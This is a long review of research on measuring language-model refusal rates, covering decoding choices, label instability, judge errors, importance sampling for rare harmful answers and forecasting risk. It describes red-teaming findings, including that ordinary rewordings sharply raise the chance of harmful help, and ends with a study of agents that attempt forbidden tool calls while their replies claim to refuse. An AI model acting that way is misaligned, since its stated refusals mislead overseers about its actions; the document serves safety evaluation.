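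Sampling one answer per request takes about as much work as generating one greedy answer, and the extra work comes only from drawing many. A single sample per request gives a noisier but unbiased estimate of the refusal rate, while greedy decoding removes the sampling noise but may bias the estimate by an unknown amount in either direction. One sample per request is usually better when a tester only wants the average refusal rate over several hundred requests. The tester needs more samples to estimate any-of-k rates or to bound the refusal rate of an individual request.

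The strongest reason to sample is that users of commercial chat services mostly get sampled answers, which is why Xie and colleagues used sampling for their main results.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic tests systematically underestimate safety risks, because rare harmful answers appear only in repeated samples and under varied prompts. They are right about rare answers to a request that the model nearly always refuses. But the claim is too broad if applied to average refusal rates, since four of the six models on SORRY-Bench complied slightly more under greedy decoding. Their argument that determinism itself creates a safety risk is more persuasive. If a deployed model always gives the same answer, anyone who finds a prompt that gets harmful help can reuse it and expect it to work every time.

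### Models that no longer accept a temperature

As of October 2026, developers can't request greedy decoding from several leading models through the provider's service. OpenAI and Anthropic state the restrictions in their developer guides.

| Models | Can a developer set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
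| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, and some values return an error |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can never set the temperature for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings, as they already had to for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini already had no adjustable temperature in 2024, so Xie and colleagues had to test them at the default of 1.0.

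A greedy test of the three OpenAI models that still allow a temperature of 0 requires switching reasoning off. The result may not apply to the same model with reasoning on, which is how GPT-6.1 Terra runs by default. Reasoning about a request before answering might make a model more or less likely to refuse it.

OpenAI also tells developers to remove the options that return token probabilities when reasoning is on. A tester could use those options to get the probability of a refusal's opening words from a single call. Without them, the tester has to estimate how likely a model is to refuse by sampling answers and counting the refusals.

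A tester may not notice that the temperature setting has no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that any temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7 "will be ignored". The same applies to Claude Sonnet 5, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Claude Fable 5.1 instead returns an error for any temperature other than the default, which would stop the test, according to LiteLLM, a tool that gives developers one interface to many companies' models.

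Someone who runs an old test program through OpenRouter with temperature set to 0 would therefore get sampled answers and no error message, and could mistakenly publish the result as a greedy refusal rate. A simple check is to send a few prompts several times each. Greedy answers should be nearly identical, while sampled answers, unless very short, will usually differ within the first sentence or two.

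The restrictions also make it harder to compare models over time. Mittal's audit of stated rules tested GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, and nobody can repeat that test on GPT-6 Astra with the same decoding. If Astra's refusal rate differed, part of the difference could come from the change to sampling. A fairer comparison would retest GPT-4.1 at temperature 1, which is possible only while its provider keeps it available. Models with public weights don't have this problem, because testers who run the models themselves choose the decoding method.

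## 876 requests under twenty decoding settings

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with public weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) at several temperatures. The figures below come from Larsen's October 2026 revision of the paper.

Each model received 876 direct harmful requests from the existing sets AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen ran every request with five different seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), which produced 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in all. For the comparison between models, Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance.

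Larsen reports a flip rate and a Safety Stability Index. The flip rate counts a request as a flip if its answers vary at all among the three labels. The index is in effect the share of a request's answers with its most common label. A request with 16 refusals and four partial answers counts as one flip and has an index of 0.8. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

| Answers compared | Answers per request | Flip rate | Mean stability index |
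|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 5 | 7.8% (average of the models) | 0.977 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5 | 19.4% (average of the models) | 0.942 |
| All four temperatures | 20 | 18% to 28%, depending on the model | 0.946 |

### More flips without more compliance

The flip rate more than doubled between temperature 0 and temperature 1.0, making the result for a given request harder to predict, but average compliance did not rise. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, with five answers per request. This complicates the usual claim that greedy tests underestimate the rate of harmful answers.

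Larsen explains the fall only tentatively, so its cause remains open. In the single-token case described earlier, a higher temperature raises small compliance probabilities and lowers large ones, so average compliance falls if the losses outweigh the gains. Suppose a model complies with 35 of the 876 requests, or 4.0%, under greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0, it complies with probability 0.6 for each of those 35 and 0.006 for each of the rest. On average, it then complies with 14 fewer of the 35 and five more of the rest, so average compliance falls to 3.0%. If it answered each request five times, however, about 57 requests would get both compliance and refusal labels.

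Larsen's results fit this pattern in one respect, which is that requests with more compliance had less stable labels. Within each model, the rank correlation between compliance and label stability was −0.47 to −0.70. Labels change most often on requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance, where sampling can change the label in either direction.

Answers may also have shifted from full to partial help at the higher temperature. Partial help accounts for many of the flips. With three labels and 20 answers per request, the flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal. Therefore, in more than half of the requests that flipped, the model moved only between refusal and partial help and never fully complied.

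Larsen also estimated how many tries a user would need to get full compliance, using the 454 of 3,504 request-model pairs in which at least one answer fully complied. The median was two tries, and 69% needed five or fewer on average. In half of these cases, then, the model complied about half the time or more, although Larsen presents the result as a danger even for requests that models usually refuse. One greedy answer would probably have revealed many of these cases. A single answer is most likely to miss the requests that need 20 tries or more, and 20 answers are too few to measure those well.

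### How the number of answers changes the flip rate

Readers need to know how many answers were sampled per request to interpret a flip rate, because each extra answer is another chance for the label to change. By the earlier two-label formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k, a request with p = 0.5 has a 94% chance of flipping over five answers, and one with p = 0.02 has a 9.6% chance.

| p | 2 answers | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
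|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 3.9% | 9.6% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Larsen's range of 18% to 28% comes from four times as many answers as the 19.4% at temperature 1.0, so the two are not directly comparable. Drawing 100 answers from the same models would produce an even higher flip rate, although the models would be no less stable.

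Different models can have the same flip rate. In one model, each answer to about 21% of requests might be equally likely to get either label, while the labels for the rest never change. In another, each answer to every request might have a 4.2% chance of getting the less common label. Both models would flip on about 19.4% of requests over five answers. Over 20 answers, the first would flip on about 21% and the second on about 58%.

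Larsen's pooled results look more like the first model, though 15 of the 20 answers came from lower temperatures, where labels change less. The stability index reflects how evenly a request's labels divide. It was below 0.70 for between 4.3% and 8.6% of requests, depending on the model tested. Those requests came closest to an even split, while many of the others whose labels changed had only one or two answers that differed from the rest.

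### What agreement with the majority can show

To find out how many answers a test needs, Larsen used Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, the larger Llama 3.1 70B. For each request, Larsen treated the most common label among all the answers as correct, then measured how often a smaller number of those answers gave the same label.

| Answers used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
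|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 10 | | | | | 97.8% |

For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends drawing one answer at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and five at 0.7 or 1.0. A tester who mixes all four temperatures should draw ten.

The 98.7% agreement between a single greedy answer and the majority label shows that the test is repeatable, but it is little evidence of safety. The majority label at temperature 0 comes from five greedy answers, which are often identical. If a model refuses a request under greedy decoding but complies in 30% of sampled answers, all five greedy answers can be refusals, which gives perfect agreement. A model that complied with every request would also have perfect agreement.

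Gemma 3 12B is a milder case of the same problem. Across 20 answers per request at four temperatures, it had the fewest unstable requests of the four models, 6.7%, but also the lowest refusal rate. Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical because they give the most stable behavior. Low temperatures help if the stable answer is a refusal, but they also make a harmful answer easier to reproduce.

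Larsen describes a request as misclassified when a single answer disagrees with the majority. This creates a different problem at temperature 1.0. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, a compliant answer correctly shows something the model does, and taking the majority of many answers would hide it.

The row for five answers shows 100% because it compares the answers with themselves, so it isn't evidence that five are enough. With p = 0.4, two new sets of five answers would have different majorities 43% of the time. A fairer check would compare each small sample with a large, separate set of answers.

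The right number of answers depends on what the tester wants to know. If a model complies with a request with probability p = 0.02, three answers have a 5.9% chance of including at least one that complies, and the tester needs 149 answers for a 95% chance. A few answers per request are enough to estimate the average rate across requests. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

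### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Larsen found that at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and the seed should not affect the answer, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding on the graphics chips that run the models in batches.

Rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

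*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete, because rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. It cites Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), which traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. If the whole batch were repeated exactly, every answer would be the same. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the small rounding differences then carry through the model's layers and from one token to the next until they change the text.

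Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the researchers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of it, compared with 26 seconds normally.

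Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often changing the batch size at temperature 0 changes an answer's label, not just its wording. In three small models, the automatically scored label changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 answers with apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a refusal in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it relies on one person's reading. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

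Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases from the three small models. The label changed in 22 of them with standard software and in none with software that used a fixed order of addition. Batch size therefore caused these changes, though larger models and other server software could behave differently.

The changes didn't consistently make models less safe. In the test of 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a further experiment that varied which other requests were in the same batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers, but the average effect was too small to detect.

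All these rates are well below Larsen's 7.8% at temperature 0. Larsen counted any change among five answers and used three labels, both of which raise the flip rate. The gap also suggests some of Larsen's flips came from the judge.

### How much the judge contributes

When a model gives identical answers to the same request, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy answers to 643 requests, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled them inconsistently for one request. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge was inconsistent on nine, or 5.8%. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

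Qwen 2.5 7B had 81 flips at temperature 0, and the judge alone caused at least nine of them. If the judge was just as inconsistent on the 722 requests whose answers were not identical, it caused about 42 more, or more than half of the flips in total. This estimate is rough because those answers may be easier or harder to label. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models.

Larsen also compared the two judges on 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at all four temperatures. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that agreement came from clear refusals. Among answers that at least one judge labeled as partial help or compliance, the two labels matched only 46% of the time. Claude labeled 8.3% of the answers as compliance, and the Llama judge labeled 5.6%. Of the 2,915 answers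 Claude labeled as compliance, the Llama judge had labeled 940 as refusals.

When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so substantial instability remains without the disputed labels. Larsen warns against treating the 9.3-point difference as the judge's error, because the judges may share mistakes and may disagree most about answers that really are borderline. Dropping answers also leaves fewer per request, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

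The basic finding still holds after these checks. Some requests get different treatment from one answer to the next, and more of them do at higher temperatures. The 3.0% compliance rate is harder to interpret because it is about as large as the difference between the two judges' compliance rates. A small change with temperature could therefore partly reflect how a judge handles less tidy answers.

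### Mixed answers from recent models

Larsen's models are small, and the newest dates from 2025. Jordan (2026) reports comparable counts for larger commercial models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The September 2026 paper mainly tests a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. To find suitable requests, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models, once each. Jordan then sent each refused prompt, except those from the sets of harmful requests, four more times in new conversations at the provider's default settings.

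Two judges from other companies labeled each answer, and Jordan kept only the labels they agreed on. A prompt counts as mixed if it had at least three agreed labels, including at least one refusal and one non-refusal.

| Model | Prompts with enough agreed labels | Mixed prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 | 1.9% |
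| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 | 11.0% |

Newer and larger models still give mixed answers, but the shares depend heavily on how the study treats disagreements between the judges. GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% under different reasonable rules. If an answer counts as a refusal only when both judges call it one, every model's share rises to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises treating the figures as orders of magnitude and not using them to rank the models.

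GPT-5.6 Sol may also vary less because its default sampling is close to deterministic. In the paper's main experiment, 23.3% of pairs of its answers to the same prompt in the same condition were identical, compared with under 0.7% for the Claude and Gemini models. Four answers that partly repeat each other give fewer chances to see a change than four independent ones. However, that experiment's questions asked for a single pick, so identical answers were more likely than with long replies.

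The counts describe a narrower group of requests than Larsen's. Every prompt had already drawn one refusal, so the table leaves out requests that a model answered the first time but might have refused later. The prompts were also benign or controversial, so many of the refusals were mistakes. Compliance is probably rarer for clearly harmful requests, and four answers would miss most of it. A request with p = 0.02, for example, has only an 8% chance of a mixed result.

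## Ten thousand answers to the same request

Larsen drew 20 answers per request, too few to measure compliance that happens once in a thousand tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 per request at temperature 1.0, plus one greedy answer, from each of five models with public weights. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a published test set, with no attack or disguise added.

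The judge was a small model trained for StrongREJECT. It scores an answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 sampled answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
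| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request and Llama-3.1-8B to five. With 10,000 samples per request, those counts rose to about 56 and 232.

The number of samples also changes which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples each, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them and Qwen to 17%. Angell and colleagues report that the order reverses after 1,000 samples per request, and that Llama is ten points worse at 10,000.

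Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. Model A has a 0.01 probability of complying each time it is given one of 20 requests out of 100. Model B has a 0.0003 probability for each of 70 requests. Both always refuse the rest. With 100 samples per request, A gives harmful help on about 13 requests and B on about two. With 10,000 samples per request, A does so on all 20 and B on about 67. Yet averaged over all 100 requests, a single answer from B is still only about a tenth as likely to comply as one from A.

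### One try compared with ten thousand

The table changes both the decoding method and the number of tries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decoding. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 1.6% to 74.0% could occur even if greedy decoding produced harmful answers more often than a single sampled try. If each request counted in the 74.0% had exactly one harmful answer in 10,000, only 0.0074% of all sampled answers would be harmful, far below the greedy rate of 1.6%.

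Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, report figures that separate the two effects. They sent 100 unaltered requests from HarmBench to Llama 3.1 8B and used the StrongREJECT judge with a lower threshold of 0.5. One greedy answer per request gave a success rate of 16%, and one sampled answer at temperature 1.0 gave 12%. Extra tries alone raised the sampled rate to 31% with ten tries, 56% with a hundred and 71% with a thousand.

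Across all the experiments, most of which used attacks, single greedy answers succeeded 16.43% of the time and single sampled answers 14.07%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

### Importance sampling

Measuring a small probability by counting harmful answers takes many answers. If the probability p of a harmful answer is 0.0001, a tester who draws 10,000 answers expects one harmful answer and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Getting the typical error down to a tenth of p takes about a million answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that the number of labeled answers needed for a given relative precision scales inversely with the failure rate.

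Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful help much more often. For each answer x, they calculate P(x), the probability that the original model would write exactly that text, and Q(x), the probability that the altered model would. Each is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The judge's verdict h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With k answers, the estimate is:

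estimate of p = (1/k) × sum over the k answers of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

Suppose the original model gives harmful help with probability 0.0001 and the altered one with probability 0.2, and that the alteration made every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from the altered model. About 200 are harmful.
2. Give each harmful answer a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, and each harmless answer a weight of 0.
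3. Add the weights, which gives 0.1, and divide by 1,000. The estimate is 0.0001.

The number of harmful answers would typically be between 187 and 213, so the estimate would be off by about 6%. Direct sampling would need around 2.5 million answers to be that precise.

In practice, the reduction in sampling is much smaller because an alteration doesn't raise the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor. Suppose the original model has two possible harmful answers. The first has probability 0.00002 in the original and 0.2 in the altered model. The second has probability 0.00008 in the original but only 0.0001 in the altered model. In 1,000 draws from the altered model, the second answer doesn't appear about 90% of the time, leaving the estimate near 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. When it appears once, its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.00082, about eight times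 the true value. The estimates average to the true value over many repetitions, but almost any single estimate is far from it.

A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a similar problem with another estimator. The altered model may learn to use one insult more often while another stays as rare as before. Extrapolating from the first insult then gives the wrong probability for insults in general.

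### How well the estimates hold up

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate probabilities from 1,000 reweighted answers, then compared the estimates with direct counts from 10,000. The two were close for most requests. The researchers report that importance sampling matched the direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability on the order of 0.0001. In separate tests of flattery and invented facts, with 20 prompts for each, the reweighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size. Their advantage was larger when the behavior was rarer.

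The direct counts are imprecise when harmful answers are rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated probability of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, which is about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and about 73% for Phi-4.

The method's accuracy is therefore unknown for the requests where it would save the most work. For one request, the paper estimates that Phi-4 has a 5 in a trillion probability of giving a harmful answer. At that rate, a tester would need to draw about 200 billion answers to expect one harmful one. The true probability could be that low, or the estimate could be too low because the altered model missed the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give.

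Other new methods reportedly reduce sampling by more, but they were tested on different behaviors and models. *ALE* describes an estimate made from 4,096 answers that would have required about 87 times as many by direct counting, and attributes part of that result to luck. The post on rare failures reports 30 times fewer samples for Qwen 3 4B.

Importance sampling in this form also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out closed commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only prompts and answers. But they used greedy decoding and estimated how often machine-generated prompts led to excessively long answers, so they didn't measure how often a model would comply with one harmful request under sampling.

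### Ordinary rewrites

Estimates that needed less computation let Angell and colleagues study many wordings. They had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to disguise it. Grok-3 declined to rewrite four requests related to biological hazards, which left 309. Many rewrites shifted the estimated probability of harmful help by several orders of magnitude.

One request asked how to spread hostility to foreigners. The rewrites mostly changed the word order and replaced words with synonyms.

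| Model | Estimated p, original wording | Estimated p, most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The right-hand column shows the highest of 25 estimates, which tends to be too high because the estimates are noisy. Angell and colleagues therefore checked the worst rewrites directly by sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the worst rewrites for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is real, although these figures describe the worst of 25 rewrites and not a typical one.

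Some rewrites also changed the request's meaning. One removed the user's admission that a credit card dispute was a trick and asked how to proceed legally. Another kept the plan to confront a neighbor but dropped the beating. A model could reasonably be more willing to answer either version, so part of the shift comes from the change in meaning, as in the rephrased benchmarks above.

Even so, a low estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from the request as a whole. If someone sends Llama-3.1-8B one of the table's 26 wordings of the request, chosen at random, the worst rewrite alone gives them about a 1% chance of harmful help on each try, roughly 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

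### Forecasting risk on new requests

A developer can test only a small part of what users will eventually ask. Angell and colleagues turned their estimates into a forecast for new wordings. Let F be the share of tested wordings whose compliance probability is at or below some threshold. If n new wordings come independently from the same source, then:

chance that at least one exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

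For example, if 1% of the tested wordings are above the threshold, F is 0.99, and the chance that at least one of 100 new wordings exceeds the threshold is 63%.

To test this, they divided the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% to make forecasts and 70% to check them. They report the forecasts approximated the results well at several thresholds. However, a random split puts rewrites of nearly all 309 requests in both groups. The test therefore shows the method can forecast results for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects. The formula also can't predict anything worse than what the tester has already seen. If no tested wording exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new wordings.

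*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a way to extrapolate beyond the worst tested request. The researchers estimate a probability for each of several hundred requests, take the ten highest and fit a trend to them. Under this trend, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for 100,000.

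They tested the method mainly on 2024 Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

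Jones and colleagues avoided most of the work of sampling by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. This measure misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether each answer contained a particular keyword. The average error in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But a keyword can also appear in a refusal or a warning, so this check can count those too.

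They suggested using importance sampling to get more accurate probability estimates with a reasonable amount of computation, and Angell and colleagues have now produced such estimates. Neither study tested the extrapolation with reweighted estimates of harmful help in place of the fixed sentences. Both forecasts also depend on future requests resembling the tested ones, which would not hold if people changed their wording after a refusal.

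### What a rare judging error does to the totals

When a tester draws 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge can wrongly count many requests as having received harmful help. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the chance that it flags at least one of 10,000 harmless answers is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A model that never gave harmful help would then appear to give it for 63% of requests, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

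The table gives the share of requests with at least one false flag for a model whose answers are all harmless.

| Harmless answers the judge flags | 1 answer per request | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

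Angell and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that judges make mistakes. They use a threshold of 0.75, stricter than Beyer and colleagues' 0.5, but report no human check of the flagged answers and no correction for false flags. The agreement between direct counts and importance sampling doesn't show that the flags are correct, because both methods use the same judge. The paper's example of a harmful answer, which scored 0.75, concerns fake identity documents. The printed part offers general information, gives a legal warning, and breaks off before the first step.

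A false-flag rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce about the 17.9% total seen for Olmo-3-7B, even if none of its answers were harmful. If false flags were equally likely for every request, the judge's false-flag rate on Olmo's answers could not be much higher than that. The same rate would explain only 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers, since the two models write differently.

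The agreement with importance sampling also makes it less likely that most of the flagged answers were ordinary refusals that the judge misread. If they were, an altered model that seldom refuses would rarely reproduce them, and the reweighted estimates from 1,000 draws would usually fall well below the direct counts, which they mostly didn't. Answers that sound helpful but contain nothing useful are a greater concern, because both the original and the altered model can produce them.

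Human checks of the same judge suggest that such errors are common among flagged answers. Two people graded 400 flagged answers for Beyer and colleagues, most of them responses to attacks. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the greedy answers, and on 54% of the answers that were the only one flagged among several samples for a request. Beyer and colleagues adjusted their success rates for these errors and found that sampling remained effective, because most successful requests had several flagged answers. But their adjusted single-try rates imply that about 79% of flags were correct, while the graders agreed with only 59% of the flags on greedy answers, so the adjustment may be too small.

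*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The share that was actually harmful is 22% according to the paper's counts, but 78% according to the percentages printed beside them. The judge's error rate is therefore unclear, but even if 78% is correct, more than a fifth of the flags were wrong. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting that request as a success, because methods that make many attempts accumulate false flags.

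That advice would help a lot here. With a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.4% of requests would get five or more false flags in 10,000 harmless answers, compared with 63% that would get at least one. But a request with a true probability of 0.0001 would almost never reach five flags either. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and a judge that misclassifies one kind of answer may flag it repeatedly.

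Reading the flagged answers would be more reliable. A reader would start with one flagged answer for each counted request, fewer than 900 across the five models, and move to the next whenever they rejected one. They would still read only a small fraction of the 15 million answers the models generated. This would also be much easier than validating the judge in advance. To show with 95% confidence that a judge flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless answers without a single false flag.

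### When rare answers matter

A person who repeatedly sends the same wording to a model with p = 0.0001 needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance of getting harmful help. With Llama-3.1-8B's worst rewrite, which has an estimated 28% chance of success per try (see above), three tries give a 63% chance. A single determined user therefore gains far more from rewording a request than from repeating it.

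Rare answers matter more when many people use the same model. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average, that produces one harmful answer a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Kim, Gu and colleagues make the same point about how reliably models refuse harmful requests. Over a million requests, a model that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times, and one that is 99.999% reliable fails ten times.

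Most requests to a chat assistant are harmless, and a model is more likely to comply with some harmful requests than with others. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and 100,000 of them seek harmful help. If the model has a 0.0001 probability of complying with each of those, users get about ten harmful answers a day. If it complies 30% of the time with 1,000 of them, those 1,000 alone produce about 300. A developer who wants to reduce the total number of harmful answers should usually start with the requests that the model refuses unreliably, and a few samples per request are enough to find them.

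The rarest answers deserve attention when a single one could do serious damage. One correct set of instructions for a weapon that could kill many people might be enough to do such damage, whereas ten more hateful posts a day would add little to what is already online. The instructions would have to be accurate and complete, which a high score from StrongREJECT's small judge can't establish.

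## When the label misstates what the model did

Suppose a model states that it always refuses a kind of request. Testers measure the gap between that rule and its behavior by counting the answers not labeled "refusal". The gap will seem too small if answers that helped are labeled "refusal", and too large if answers that gave no real help are labeled "compliance". Some of these errors are the judge's mistakes, but others arise because the text of an answer doesn't show everything that happened.

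### Refusing in words and acting through a tool

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to search a database. A judge that reads only the agent's reply to the user has no record of these calls.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model attempts a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its reply. In February 2026 they tested six leading models as assistants in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools, which returned invented records. They made seven forbidden requests in each field, such as one for everything on the patients in a clinical trial. Five used a known attack technique, and the other two were plain requests.

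They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In one version they kept the instructions neutral, in another they told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and in a third they encouraged it to call tools freely. They ran every combination three times at temperature 0.3 and obtained 13,533 usable runs of the forbidden requests.

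A program checked each run for forbidden calls and searched the final reply for refusal phrases. The GAP rate is the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call but its final reply refused and revealed no personal data.

| Model | GAP rate, neutral instructions | GAP rate, safety instructions | GAP rate, instructions to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 4% |
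| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8% | 6% | 9% |
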